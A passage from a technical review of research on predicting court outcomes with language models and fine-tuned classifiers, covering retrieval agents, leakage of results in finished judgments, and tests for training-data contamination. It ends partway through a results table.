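Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Precedent-Enhanced Legal Judgment Prediction with LLM and Domain-Model Collaboration*, divided the work between small trained models and text-davinci-003. A small classifier knows every official charge from training but is easily misled by surface wording. A GPT model is better at comparing two stories but did not know the list of labels. Their system works in four steps:

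1. The GPT model condenses the facts under three headings: what the defendant intended, what the defendant did, and what happened afterwards, such as a surrender.
2. A classifier, for instance BERT, reads the original facts and proposes three candidate outcomes.
3. A search model finds, for each candidate, the most similar case with that outcome in a database of 4,000 past cases.
4. The GPT model reads the new case beside the three past cases and picks one of the candidates.

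The system repeats this for the law article, the charge and the prison term, adding each answer to the prompt for the next. In one case, a defendant rented cars and sold them as his own. BERT predicted contract fraud, apparently because the word "contract" appeared in the facts. After comparing the past cases, the GPT model correctly chose ordinary fraud, since the contract was only a means to commit the crime.

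On CAIL2018, where the facts average 289 words, BERT alone found the right charge in 89.1% of cases and text-davinci-003 alone in 25.9%. Together they reached 95.0%. On a second test set of 1,698 cases from after the model's training cut-off, the combination scored 94.2%. This fell to 83.5% without the past cases and to 42.3% without the shortlist of candidate charges.

This result is also historical, because it depends on text-davinci-003, which is no longer available. The division of labour is still relevant, since a court may have hundreds of possible outcomes whose names a general model does not use.

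### Training on past cases

Researchers can also use the past cases to fine-tune a model. Shui and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a much smaller model than GPT-4, on the 1,120 cases that the search program used. It was right on 68.0% of the test cases, compared with 74.5% for GPT-4 at its best. When trained on the full set of about 100,000 cases, BERT reached 89.6%. GPT-4 was therefore the better choice only when labelled cases were scarce. The researchers warn that BERT may have learned superficial patterns in the wording, which might not hold in another court or a later year.

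### Agents that look up the law

An agent can search for law while it works on the case. This addresses the weakness of syllogism prompting, which relies on the model to remember the rule. Yang, Deng and Dou (2025) built such a system in *GLARE*, using two open models from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, and presented it at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

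GLARE starts with the model's guesses at the charge. Software then adds charges that resemble each guess or often occur alongside it in past cases. For the phone case, a first guess of theft would probably lead the software to add robbery. Next, the model receives five similar past cases, each with an explanation that a language model wrote in advance of why its charge applies and the neighbouring ones do not. Finally, the model reasons through the candidates and searches official legal sources on the web whenever it lacks a definition or a threshold.

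The test used 1,000 CAIL2018 cases spread evenly over 190 charges, with an average length of 410 words. The comparison included no GPT model.

| Method | Accuracy on charges | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B with the facts only | 82.5% | 80.9 |
| QwQ-32B with general web search | 81.8% | 79.3 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.8% | 83.3 |
| QwQ-32B with five similar cases | 89.4% | 87.1 |
| GLARE on QwQ-32B | 89.7% | 88.6 |

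Most of GLARE's improvement came from the similar cases. The rest of its design added 0.3 points of accuracy and 1.5 points of macro-F1. General web search alone did slightly worse than no search. Yang and colleagues report larger gains on rare and easily confused charges.

A search also fails if the agent asks for the wrong thing. *LegalEvolver* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) gives the example of someone who borrows a phone and runs off with it. The agent should search for whether the victim meant to hand over the phone for good, because that separates fraud from theft. Searching for "elements of the crime of fraud" does not help.

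LegalEvolver trains Qwen3-8B, a small Alibaba model, to write better search queries. The model can search law articles, past cases, judicial interpretations and sentencing guidelines up to ten times per case. It attempts each training case many times. A larger model then compares the searches in attempts that reached the right judgment with those in attempts that did not, and turns the differences into criteria for a good search. For example, a search about sentencing should state the charge, the amount and any mitigating circumstances. In the next round of training, Qwen3-8B is rewarded for correct judgments and for searches that meet the criteria. The researchers then rewrite the criteria based on the improved model's searches and repeat the process.

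They tested it on 1,000 CAIL2018 cases averaging 438 words. All the figures are accuracies in percent.

| Method | Law article | Charge | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the facts only | 60.9 | 56.9 | 8.7 |
| Qwen-Max, a larger Alibaba model, with the facts only | 78.8 | 76.4 | 10.5 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.4 | 19.2 |
| GLARE on Qwen3-8B | 76.9 | 76.1 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on successful searches | 79.9 | 76.6 | 20.0 |
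| LegalEvolver on Qwen3-8B | 82.1 | 79.4 | 22.1 |

Most of LegalEvolver's gain over the untrained model came from ordinary fine-tuning on successful searches. The special training on search questions added another two to three points. A fine-tuned BERT, which does no searching, scored only three points lower than LegalEvolver on charges. On a second collection, where cases have several defendants and average 1,226 words, LegalEvolver scored five points higher than BERT on both charges and prison terms. The main comparison again includes no OpenAI model, so it does not show how much a recent GPT model would gain from the same tools.

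### Yes or no, a charge, a prison term, a sum of money

Predicting a yes-or-no outcome can be harder than choosing among 190 charges. GLARE picked the right charge in 90% of cases, while the best of Fernandes's fine-tuned GPT models was right on 73% of yes-or-no predictions for Strasbourg. The courts and documents differ, but the gap probably arises because a Chinese fact description usually contains the conduct that defines the crime, whereas a Strasbourg judgment often depends on how the judges weigh the facts.

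A model asked yes-or-no questions can also answer yes too often. Shui and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the law article for each charge the search had suggested and asked whether the defendant was guilty of it. The model answered yes for 94.5% of the correct charges, but only 27.3% of its yes answers were right. A model with this tendency would find A guilty of robbery, theft and perhaps injury for taking one phone.

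Prison terms are harder to predict than charges because the deciding rule is often not in the statute. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a man in Hunan who took 50,000 yuan for timber that he falsely claimed to own. The statute sets a term of up to three years if the amount is "large" and three to ten years if it is "huge". Only Hunan's own rules classify 50,000 yuan as huge. The man confessed and repaid the money, the victim forgave him, and the court sentenced him to three years. Wu and colleagues' method, which uses statutes and past cases, suggested one to two years.

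Chen and colleagues trained an agent based on Qwen3-8B to search statutes, legal books, past cases and sentencing guidelines, and to list the sentencing factors before it answers. It predicts a term, which software sorts into one of ten bands, such as six to nine months or more than ten years. It chose the right band in 46.2% of CAIL2018 cases, which average 316 words, and in 44.3% of the newer cases that Wu and colleagues had collected. A simple classifier that uses only word weights scored 42.1% and 33.2%, so the agent's advantage was small on the old cases and larger on the new ones. Accuracy by band is a rough measure, because a prediction that is one month off can land in the wrong band, while a prediction of 11 years counts as correct when the court gave 15.

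Models can also be asked to predict an amount of money, which has no fixed set of possible answers. When the European Court of Human Rights finds a violation, it can award compensation for suffering or distress, but it publishes no formula for the amount. Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, collected 14,575 judgments and tested models on the latest 2,897, from December 2021 to March 2026. The models received the facts section, the articles that the Court had found violated and some economic figures for the country. These inputs averaged 1,945 words, with a maximum of 43,395. Most of this input comes from the judgment itself, so the test is not a forecast.

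The main measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and the actual award:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |predicted award − actual award|.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Always guess €3,200, the median award in the training cases | €11,006 |
| CatBoost, a conventional program trained on facts in table form | €9,881 |
| GPT-5.4, plain question | €25,438 |
| GPT-5.4, guided through five steps of reasoning | €16,266 |
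| GPT-5.4, guided steps and up to five similar past cases with their awards | €22,051 |

GPT-5.4 did worse than the constant guess with every prompt. When the researchers replaced the facts section with a list of key features averaging about 100 words, its error with guided steps fell to €14,384, still worse than the constant guess. The length of the text was therefore only part of the problem.

A few huge overestimates can dominate this average. In a case with 195 applicants, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus predicted €1.5 million, apparently by multiplying an amount per person, while the Court had awarded €7,500 in total. That error alone adds about €515 to the average over all 2,897 cases. With the plain question, GPT-5.4's answer was within 50% of the actual award in 37% of cases, compared with 17% for CatBoost. However, half of GPT-5.4's answers were off by €4,800 or more, while half of CatBoost's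 were off by €2,315 or more. GPT-5.4 is a poor choice for estimating the total that a state may have to pay across many cases, and its answer in a single case may be far too high.

Part of the error is unavoidable with these inputs. In a third of the test cases the Court awarded nothing, often because it considered the finding of a violation sufficient or because the applicant had claimed no money. Pu and colleagues withheld the passages that explain this, and GPT-5.4 almost never predicted zero. When they gave two agents, built on Qwen3.5-Plus and a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, the applicants' claims and the Court's reasoning on compensation, the errors roughly halved. Because the experiment added both at once, it does not show how much the claims alone would help a litigant, who would not have the Court's reasoning before the judgment.

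### Results from models that OpenAI has withdrawn

OpenAI runs most of its models on its own servers and retires old versions. Once a version is gone, researchers cannot test it on new cases, try a different prompt or check a surprising score. They can only rebuild the method around another model, and the results may differ greatly. Wu and colleagues' method shows this on cases from CAIL2018:

| Who ran the method | Model that made the final choice | Charge | Prison term |
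|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, 2023 | text-davinci-003 | 95.0% | 48.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | GPT-4o-mini | not tested | 27.5% |
| Yang and colleagues (LegalEvolver), 2026 | Qwen3-8B | 69.0% | 20.1% |

The table does not prove that text-davinci-003 was the better model, because Chen and colleagues also replaced the search component, and the LegalEvolver test spread its cases evenly over all charges, which gives rare charges more weight. The original model is no longer available, so nobody can separate the effects of these differences. The length of the inputs is also uncertain. Wu and colleagues give an average of 462 words for their 1,698 newer cases, while Chen and colleagues give 1,170 for what should be the same cases, perhaps because they counted differently.

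An exact version name helps others repeat a test only while that version is available. Pu and colleagues write "GPT-5.4" in their paper and keep the precise version and the date of access in their run records. They also ran each prompt only once, so their scores do not show how much the answers vary. One of their models, GPT-OSS-20B, can be downloaded by anyone. A researcher who keeps a copy can repeat the test in ten years, even if OpenAI withdraws the model. The lowest error for GPT-OSS-20B on the full facts was €11,674, also worse than always guessing €3,200.

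## Judgments that give away their own result

Most of the scores so far come from tests on judgments, which courts write after deciding the case. Leakage is anything in the input that gives away the outcome. A model that uses leakage can score well without being able to forecast undecided cases.

### Why researchers test on finished judgments

Few courts publish what the parties submitted. For example, a case in the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes between workers and employers, starts with the worker's claim form and the employer's response form. A forecast would naturally start from those two documents, but Watson and colleagues point out that researchers mostly cannot get them. The tribunal's decisions are public, and the Cambridge Law Corpus, a research collection of UK cases, contains 52,339 of them.

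Judgments are also convenient because each one contains both the input and the correct answer. *Legal Fact Prediction*, a study of Chinese civil cases described below, used simple text patterns to extract the facts and results from the judgments, which follow a fixed structure.

A collection of judgments leaves out every case that ended without one. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, sampled 102,721 civil cases from federal and state courts in 12 US states and found that 34% had settled. A test that contains only judgments cannot show how well a model predicts settlements, which litigants also want to know about.

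### How the result gets into the text

In an invented tribunal case, Ms Hale claims unfair dismissal and unpaid holiday pay. The judgment contains this passage:

"Ms Hale supervised the night shift. Her manager dismissed her on 4 May for taking two damaged kettles. Company policy required an interview with every witness. The manager did not interview the colleague who had told Ms Hale to take the kettles. Ms Hale failed to establish that the company owed her holiday pay. Her complaint of unfair dismissal succeeds."

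| Words in the passage | What a program can infer | Kind of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| "Her complaint of unfair dismissal succeeds" | She won this claim | Stated result |
| "failed to establish that the company owed her" | She lost the holiday pay claim | Implied result |
| "required an interview with every witness", "did not interview the colleague" | The tribunal probably thought the investigation unfair | Selected facts |

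Software can find most stated results, but a filter that deletes every sentence containing "dismissed" would remove both "the claim is dismissed" and the fact that the manager dismissed Ms Hale. Phrases that imply a result are harder to list, because judges have many ways of writing that they did not believe someone.

When the choice of facts gives away the result, there is no particular passage to delete. The interview policy existed before the hearing, and Ms Hale could have mentioned it in her claim form. But her form might also have contained pages about a lost bonus and her manager's manners, which the tribunal left out because they didn't affect its decision. If the company had won, the tribunal might instead have written that Ms Hale had signed a rule against removing stock. Medvedeva and colleagues point out that the European Court of Human Rights may also bring out facts that its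 investigation uncovered.

### The Employment Tribunal study

In a July 2026 paper, Watson and colleagues measured how much a program gains from leakage, using 33,158 claims from 13,253 tribunal judgments. They predicted individual claims instead of whole cases because a tribunal often upholds one claim and rejects another, as in Ms Hale's case. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%. The remaining 11.7% had some other result, such as an order to produce more evidence.

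The models received a description of the claim, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 81 tokens, rather than the judgment itself. The summaries came from an earlier project by Xie, Steffek and colleagues (2024). *The CLC-UKET Dataset* describes how they used GPT-4-turbo to extract the facts, claims, outcome and reasons from each judgment. The prompt was meant to keep the outcome out of the facts.

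It did so only in part. Two law PhD students who specialise in employment law predicted the results of 1,128 test claims, seeing only what the models saw, and noted whether the text revealed each result. At least one of them marked it as revealed in 289 claims, or 25.6%. Another expert had read the full judgments and recorded the true outcomes.

Most of the classifiers scored clearly higher on the marked claims than on the others. The exception was a program that counted single words, probably because the clues are usually in phrases. For example, "failed" alone could refer to a machine, while "claimant failed to" usually refers to the case.

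The main experiments used a classifier that gives a weight to each of the 5,000 most common three-word phrases in the training texts. DeepSeek's model labeled 200 of these phrases, or 4%, as plausibly disclosing the result. Watson and colleagues then ran the classifier with and without those 200 phrases.

| Phrases available in training | Phrases available in the test | Macro-F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
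| All 5,000 | All 5,000 | 62.27 |
| Only the 200 leaking phrases | Only the 200 leaking phrases | 56.07 |
| All 5,000 | All except the 200 | 60.85 |
| All except the 200 | All except the 200 | 61.62 |

A program given only the 200 giveaway phrases scored within about six points of the result with the full text. It also beat the law students, who scored about 51 after reading the whole summary. Always answering "loss" would score about 22 if the test set has the same mix of outcomes as the whole collection. DeepSeek's model scored 47 with no solved examples and 54 with five. The paper states that every model beat the students, but by these figures DeepSeek's model did so only with the examples.

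Removing the phrases lowered the classifier's score slightly, by 1.4 points when they were missing only from the test data and by 0.65 points when they were missing from the training data too. Watson and colleagues conclude that researchers can still use post-hoc judgments if they check them for leakage, because a model can find a useful signal without the shortcuts.

### Whether masking solves the problem

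The loss after retraining may be small because the classifier learned from facts that bear on the result, as Watson and colleagues believe, or because it switched to other clues that the mask did not cover. For example, a tribunal that writes "claimant failed to" in one sentence may well write in the next that it preferred the manager's account, so a classifier that loses the first clue still has the second. The scores in the table cannot distinguish between these explanations.

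The experiment depends heavily on the quality of its list of 200 phrases. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases without seeing how the model had sorted them. They agreed with each other on 22. The model agreed with the PhD candidate on 20 and with the professor on 16, about what a coin toss would give. Watson and colleagues argue that the list only needs to be rich in strong clues, not perfect. Such a list is enough to show that leakage can produce a high score, but showing that a model without leakage would keep its score requires that none of the remaining phrases give away the result. If 5% of the other 4,800 phrases also did so, they would number 240, more than the study removed.

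The list probably also includes phrases that do not give away the result. One possible example is "unauthorised deduction from", which made the classifier more likely to predict "win". A worker whose employer has withheld pay would use those words in the claim form, since they are the ordinary name for that kind of claim. If such claims succeed more often than others, the phrase is fair evidence, and part of the score of 56.07 comes from legitimate evidence.

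The 25.6% figure probably understates leakage in the broad sense. The students were told to answer "none" when the text did not explicitly state the outcome, so they may not have marked implied results, and they almost certainly did not mark leakage through the selection of facts.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to GPT models. The masking experiments used only the phrase classifier, and the one language model that made predictions came from DeepSeek. A GPT model does not depend on fixed three-word sequences, so masking might remove less of what it uses. For example, it could infer the result from "the manager's account was consistent throughout", a sentence that no list of common phrases would catch. The inputs were also very short, and a 2,000-word facts section has many more places for a clue than an 80-word summary. A better test would compare a GPT model's predictions on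 a sample of summaries with its predictions on versions that lawyers had rewritten in neutral words, without any finding about who was right.

### How lawyers compare on the same text

In the earlier study by Xie and colleagues, two law PhD candidates outperformed four models at predicting the results of 1,371 tribunal cases. The candidates and the models all worked from GPT-4-turbo's summaries and chose between "wins", "loses", "partly wins" and "other". The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4-turbo, and two smaller ones, BERT and T5, that the researchers had fine-tuned on 11,838 cases.

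| Predictor | F1, weighted by number of cases | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Law PhD candidates | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| T5, fine-tuned | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4-turbo, two similar cases in the prompt | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, five similar cases in the prompt | 0.55 | 0.44 |

Xie and colleagues published the weighted scores, and the macro-F1 column is the plain average of their scores for each outcome. The candidates led the GPT models by 12 points on the weighted score but by only 3 or 4 on macro-F1. The lead is smaller on macro-F1 largely because of the "other" category, which contained 11 of the 1,371 cases. The candidates got none of those 11 right.

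Watson and colleagues used macro-F1 and a larger "other" category, which may be one reason their students did worse than the models. Unlike the other study, theirs scored single claims. The two studies do not settle whether models predict tribunal results better than lawyers. Both sets of lawyers worked from short extracts, without the file or the client, and Watson and colleagues expected theirs to spend about a minute and a half on each claim.

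The summaries also lost information. Xie and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tribunal rejected because it was late. The summary may not mention the timing, so both the lawyers and the models have to guess. A summary written from a judgment can therefore omit a date that both parties knew from the start, even if it includes a clue that nobody had before the decision.

### Documents written before the judgment

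Researchers can avoid all this by using documents that existed before the court decided, as Medvedeva and colleagues did in their 2021 Strasbourg experiment. The table gives the macro-F1 of their best program for each year, on the facts from the judgment and on the summary the Court published before the judgment.

| Year of the decision | Facts from the judgment | Summary published earlier | Difference |
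|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| 2017 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 2018 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 2019 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| 2020 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

Forecasting scores barely changed over the five years, although the training set grew from 640 cases to 2,264. Scores on judgments varied much more. The two BERT models usually beat the simpler word-counting program on judgments but had no clear advantage on the earlier summaries. Ranking models on text written after the decision may therefore be little help in choosing one for forecasting.

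Length does not explain the difference. The earlier summary averages about 1,800 words, only roughly 200 fewer than the facts in a judgment. When Medvedeva and colleagues cut words from the middle of the judgment text to match the lengths, the word-counting program's score for 2019 rose from 0.79 to 0.83. The 100 phrases the program weighted most heavily averaged 2.5 words in the judgments and 1.4 in the earlier summaries, where common terms such as "public prosecutor" dominated. This fits the tribunal study, where the clues were also in phrases rather than single words.

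The results give some support to the other explanation, that a summary of one party's story contains less information. In 2019 the best forecasting program had an F1 of 0.73 for cases with a violation and only 0.57 for cases without one, while the best program using judgments scored 0.93 and 0.91. A program that has read only the complaint has little basis for spotting a weak one. Medvedeva and colleagues also cite a US study by Branting and others of complaints about lawyers' misconduct. Using only the text of a complaint, a program predicted whether the bar association would investigate with an F1 of 0.52. The score rose to 0.70 once the association's staff had added codes for the type of allegation, so later documents can help a program without containing the decision.

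Lera and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They made a new forecast at every filing in US civil cases, 835,190 filings and orders in all, so their program had more of the record each time. If missing information were the main obstacle, one would expect the forecasts to become more certain as documents accumulated, but among cases of similar length they did not. However, this result concerns the program's certainty, not its accuracy. The program also received the text of the filings only as embeddings and other numerical features, so it may have missed details that a lawyer would notice.

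The Strasbourg differences of 16 to 27 points are therefore best read as an upper limit on what leakage added in those years. Giving a model both parties' pre-judgment submissions from the same cases could show how much of the difference remains.

The US study also shows how to build a test without hindsight. A language model answered fixed questions about each filing, and a conventional program, not a language model, combined the answers with other information, such as how similar earlier cases had ended, to estimate the probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss or a settlement. Lera and colleagues imposed three restrictions:

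- They removed the filing that recorded the outcome and everything filed on or after that date.
- When the program compared a case with similar ones, or looked up the record of a judge or law firm, it used only cases that had ended before the new case began.
- They trained on the 80% of cases that started earliest and tested on the rest.

The program was right for 61% of the filings, while always answering "settlement" would have been right for 45%. When it gave a win a probability above 90%, it was right 97% of the time, and for a loss, 95%, but it gave probabilities that high for only about one filing in twenty. The 61% counts filings, not cases, so a lawsuit with 50 filings weighs as much as 50 lawsuits with one filing each. The program also had information about earlier rulings in the same case, such as a partial summary judgment. Litigants would know of these rulings too, but only after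 the lawsuit began, so the 61% doesn't measure how well the program could predict a result before a plaintiff sues.

### Using only the parts of a judgment that existed at the hearing

When no earlier documents are available, researchers can try to reconstruct them from the judgment. Nigam, Deroy and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Legal Judgement Prediction in a Realistic Scenario*, did this for Supreme Court of India judgments in the ILDC collection. A trained program sorted the sentences of each judgment by function, such as facts, arguments or rulings by lower courts. The researchers kept only the information the judges would have had when the case came up, and asked GPT-3.5 Turbo whether the appeal would succeed.

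| Input | GPT-3.5 Turbo, F1 |
|---|---|
| Facts | 0.695 |
| Facts, statutes and precedents | 0.696 |
| The above and lower-court rulings | 0.717 |
| The above and the parties' arguments | 0.737 |
| The above, with "Think Step by Step" added to the prompt | 0.740 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo could take in only 4,096 tokens, so the researchers split longer inputs into pieces of 2,048 words and used the majority answer. They counted a tie as a win for the appellant.

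Nigam and colleagues conclude that statutes and precedents significantly improve prediction, but these added a tenth of a point for GPT-3.5 Turbo and nearly three points for the larger of two Llama 2 models from Meta. GPT-3.5 Turbo's gains came from the lower courts' rulings and the arguments, which a lawyer preparing the appeal would have.

These scores are lower than those of programs that read the end of the same court's judgments. GPT-J correctly predicted 83.7% of the Indian cases when Prasad and colleagues gave it the last 2,048 tokens of each judgment, with only the verdict removed. Part of the difference is because GPT-J was fine-tuned and GPT-3.5 Turbo was not. The two studies also used different measures.

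The reconstruction removes the reasoning and the result, provided the sorting program makes no mistakes. But the judges still chose which facts to recount, which of the parties' arguments to mention and which precedents to cite, and they did so knowing how the appeal ended. A precedent that the losing side relied on may be missing because the court did not think it worth discussing. The test is stricter than one on full judgments, but the input still differs from what counsel had before the hearing.

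### Predicting the facts that a court will find

*Legal Fact Prediction* addresses the step before a court applies the law, when the court decides which version of events the evidence supports. A program that receives the court's own findings skips this step, although many civil disputes are mostly about the facts.

One case in the study is about a restaurant lease. The landlord claimed 142,082 yuan, arguing in part that the tenant had still not moved out by 7 July 2023. The tenant offered a closure application and a chat record as evidence that the restaurant had closed on 31 May. The court found that the tenant had not left before 7 July and owed rent for June, and awarded the landlord 35,752 yuan. Anyone who predicts the award from the court's findings doesn't have to decide which date to accept.

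The researchers collected 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, with 1,630 claims, and asked models whether the court would grant each claim fully, partly or not at all. They compared three inputs: the list of evidence from both sides, the same list with a statement of facts that the model had first inferred from it, and the court's findings.

| Cases | GPT-4o, evidence only | GPT-4o, evidence and inferred facts | GPT-4o, court's findings |
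|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.67% | 51.47% | 55.77% |
| Defendant submitted evidence | 50.91% | 49.39% | 52.02% |
| Defendant submitted none | 50.31% | 54.67% | 61.53% |

The most common result was a fully granted claim, so always predicting that result would be right for 38.7% of claims. GPT-4o did better than that with every input, but it was still wrong on almost half of the claims. Giving it the court's findings raised its score by five points, and having it infer the facts first recovered less than one of those points. The paper reports that this step closed 38.5% of the gap, but that figure is an average over four general models. For GPT-4o the share is about 16%.

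When both sides had submitted evidence, inferring the facts first made GPT-4o's predictions slightly worse. These are the disputed cases, in which a forecast would be most useful. Changing only the order of the evidence also affected the predictions. When the plaintiff's evidence came last, GPT-4o predicted a complete win for the plaintiff in 16.3% of these cases, and its accuracy was 42.2%. When the defendant's evidence came last, it predicted a complete win for the plaintiff in 12.3%, and its accuracy was 48.8%.

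Even this design has some hindsight in it, because the evidence lists come from published judgments. The researchers extracted the lists with GPT-4o and then checked them by hand. The lists are the judges' short descriptions of the exhibits, and a photograph or a recording loses most of its detail in one line of text. A litigant would have the exhibits themselves. GPT-4o's 50.67% could therefore be too high because of the hindsight, or too low because of the missing detail.

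### What to check in a reported score

If a company announces that its GPT-based product predicts 85% of tribunal cases correctly, that figure means little until the company answers several questions.

- Who wrote the input, and when? If a court wrote it after deciding, the product has classified finished cases, and 85% is not an estimate of how it will do for a client whose case is pending.
- Did anyone who knew the result prepare the input? A summary that GPT-4-turbo wrote from the full judgment can leak even when its prompt forbids it. The same goes for a person who shortens the file by hand.
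- What is the score on cases without leakage? In a test of 1,000 cases, suppose 256 leak and the model gets 95% of those right but only 62% of the others. The overall accuracy is 70%, and a client should expect something closer to 62%.
- How did people mark the leakage? The company should publish the instructions, say whether implied results counted, and report how often two reviewers agreed.
- How well do crude methods do on the same cases? The comparison should include always giving the most common outcome, and a classifier that has only the giveaway phrases. If the giveaway phrases alone reach 80%, the product's 85% is not impressive.
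- Do the test cases come later than the training cases? Any search for similar cases must also stop at the date of the forecast, since a later appeal in the same dispute can contain the answer.
- Which cases are missing? A collection of judgments has no settlements, and Xie and colleagues also dropped every decision of a single page.
- What does the score count? Accuracy per filing, per claim and per case can differ, and so can weighted and macro-F1, as the law students' results show.
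- Did the court decide the cases after the model's training cut-off? If not, the model may have read the judgment in training, and removing every clue from the input would not help.

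## Cases the model has already seen in training

Even if a lawyer removes every hint of the result from the summary of Ms Hale's tribunal case, a model may still predict the outcome correctly because its training data included the judgment or an article about it. This problem is called contamination. Only the developer can search the training data for the case, whereas anyone with the prompt can check it for leakage.

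### Why the training data probably includes court decisions

Courts publish decisions in bulk, and developers train models on large amounts of public text. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) draws on a collection of 165 million decisions from 20 jurisdictions.

A model can also learn a case's result without seeing the judgment, for instance from news reports, law firm newsletters or later cases. US judges often cite an earlier case and add its holding, the legal ruling it stands for, in brackets. The training data may therefore repeat the result of a much-cited case hundreds of times, which makes a model more likely to memorise it than a tribunal decision that nobody cites. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that in early experiments models had memorised cases, especially widely discussed ones. For this reason, *LP-Eval* (2026),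 a dataset built on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, pairs five much-cited decisions with five recent ones.

Outsiders cannot check directly whether a GPT model saw a case in training, because OpenAI does not disclose its training data. Asking the model is unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, asked a GPT-4o version with a stated cut-off of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting. When they told it that its cut-off was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They could not confirm that the model had data from after October, since newspapers that month had already discussed a possible visit and the model might have guessed the day.

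Researchers therefore have to infer contamination from how a model answers.

### Cases decided after the cut-off

The most direct test uses cases that the model cannot have seen. The training data for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models ended in September 2021, so Wu and colleagues limited their second test set to Chinese criminal cases from 2022 onwards. The cases came from the same official website as the CAIL2018 cases, and they kept only charges that occur in both sets. The table shows how often each model, working alone, predicted the right charge.

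| Model | CAIL2018 | Cases from 2022 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 25.9% | 44.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 49.7% | 58.4% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 89.1% | 80.5% |

Both GPT models did better on the new cases, so memory of those cases cannot explain their scores. They may still have memorised some of the old ones, because other differences between the two sets, such as the length of the fact descriptions, could hide the effect. Such differences can matter a lot. BERT scored almost nine points lower on the new set, although its training cases included neither test set. If a GPT model had dropped that far, a researcher might wrongly have blamed contamination.

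Ovcharov reduced this problem by comparing models with different training cut-offs. The nine models, none from OpenAI, mostly had to identify the court, document type or subject of European decisions. Only one task, on French cases, involved predicting an outcome. All nine models were less accurate on decisions from 2025 onwards than on those up to 2023, by 0.3 to 3.0 points. If memory were the cause, the drop should be largest for models that could have seen only the older decisions. Two models with cut-offs in December 2023 and August 2024 lost 2.4 and 2.1 points, well within the range of the others, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest, lost the most. Ovcharov concludes that the comparison limits how large the effect of memorisation could be but does not exclude it.

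A test set of this kind goes out of date as developers train newer models. Wu and colleagues' cases were new to GPT-3.5, but a model with a 2025 cut-off may have seen all of them. Wu and colleagues published the set with its answers, so later models could also learn the answers from there. When Chen and colleagues reused the cases in 2026 with a model built on Qwen3-8B, the model's correct predictions could have come from memory.

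### A decision from April 2025

Suppose the European Court of Human Rights publishes a judgment on 15 April 2025, and a researcher tests GPT-5.4 on it a year later. Raina and colleagues give GPT-5.4's training cut-off as 31 August 2025. The judgment and any commentary on it could therefore have entered the training data in the four and a half months before the cut-off.

| Decision published | What a correct answer from GPT-5.4 could come from |
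|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The case documents or memory of the judgment |
| 15 October 2025 | Probably the case documents, but the stated cut-off may not be exact |
| After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in 2026 | The case documents, provided the model cannot search the web |

The middle row is uncertain, according to Paleka and colleagues, because developers publish cut-offs to tell users when answers may be out of date, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing later. A cut-off may also cover only the main training data, while the developer keeps collecting material such as users' ratings of answers. The researchers recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated date, or testing only on events after the model's release.

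The training data may include earlier rulings by the national courts in the same dispute. This does not make a forecast invalid, because a lawyer preparing the case would have those rulings too.

The researcher could instead use GPT-4o, which has a stated training cut-off of October 2023, but would then be testing an outdated model. Raina and colleagues chose a recent model, GPT-5.4, and accepted some risk that it had already seen their cases. They estimate that about half of the 30 cases could fall within its training period.

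### Replacing names and citations

Another test disguises the case. If a model relies on recognising it, the score should fall when the names change.

Arvin (2025), in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, tried this on CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 multiple-choice questions drawn from US court opinions. Each question shows a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, with the bracketed holding removed. The model picks the missing holding from five options, four of which come from other cases.

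Arvin tested GPT-4o on the original passages and on versions that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten with invented parties, courts, years and page numbers but the same legal argument. For example, "Harmon v. OKI Sys., 115 F.3d 477" became "Taylor v. XYZ Corp., 123 P.2d 789". GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell only from 0.744 to 0.728, and 88% of its answers stayed the same.

This suggests that GPT-4o did not depend on the names. Arvin calls the result "not conclusive". The rewriting changed only about 10% of a typical passage, so a model trained on the original opinion could still recognise the rest. The 12% of answers that changed are also hard to interpret, because GPT-4o might have answered some of those questions differently after any rewording.

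Disguising a case is harder when the model has to predict its outcome, because unusual facts can identify a case as well as a name. One Supreme Court case concerned an Air Force officer and rabbi whose superiors forbade him to wear a yarmulke in uniform. Anyone who has read about it will recognise it without the names, but removing those facts would leave the model no basis for a prediction.

### Giving the citation without the text

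A tester can also do the reverse and show the model only the citation, so that it has to rely on what it learned in training. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) ran this test and Arvin's on 406 CaseHOLD questions in October 2026. The ten models included "decision models" such as Perplexity's pplx-decider, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

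| Model | Original passage | Names and citations replaced | Citation of the case removed | Citation only |
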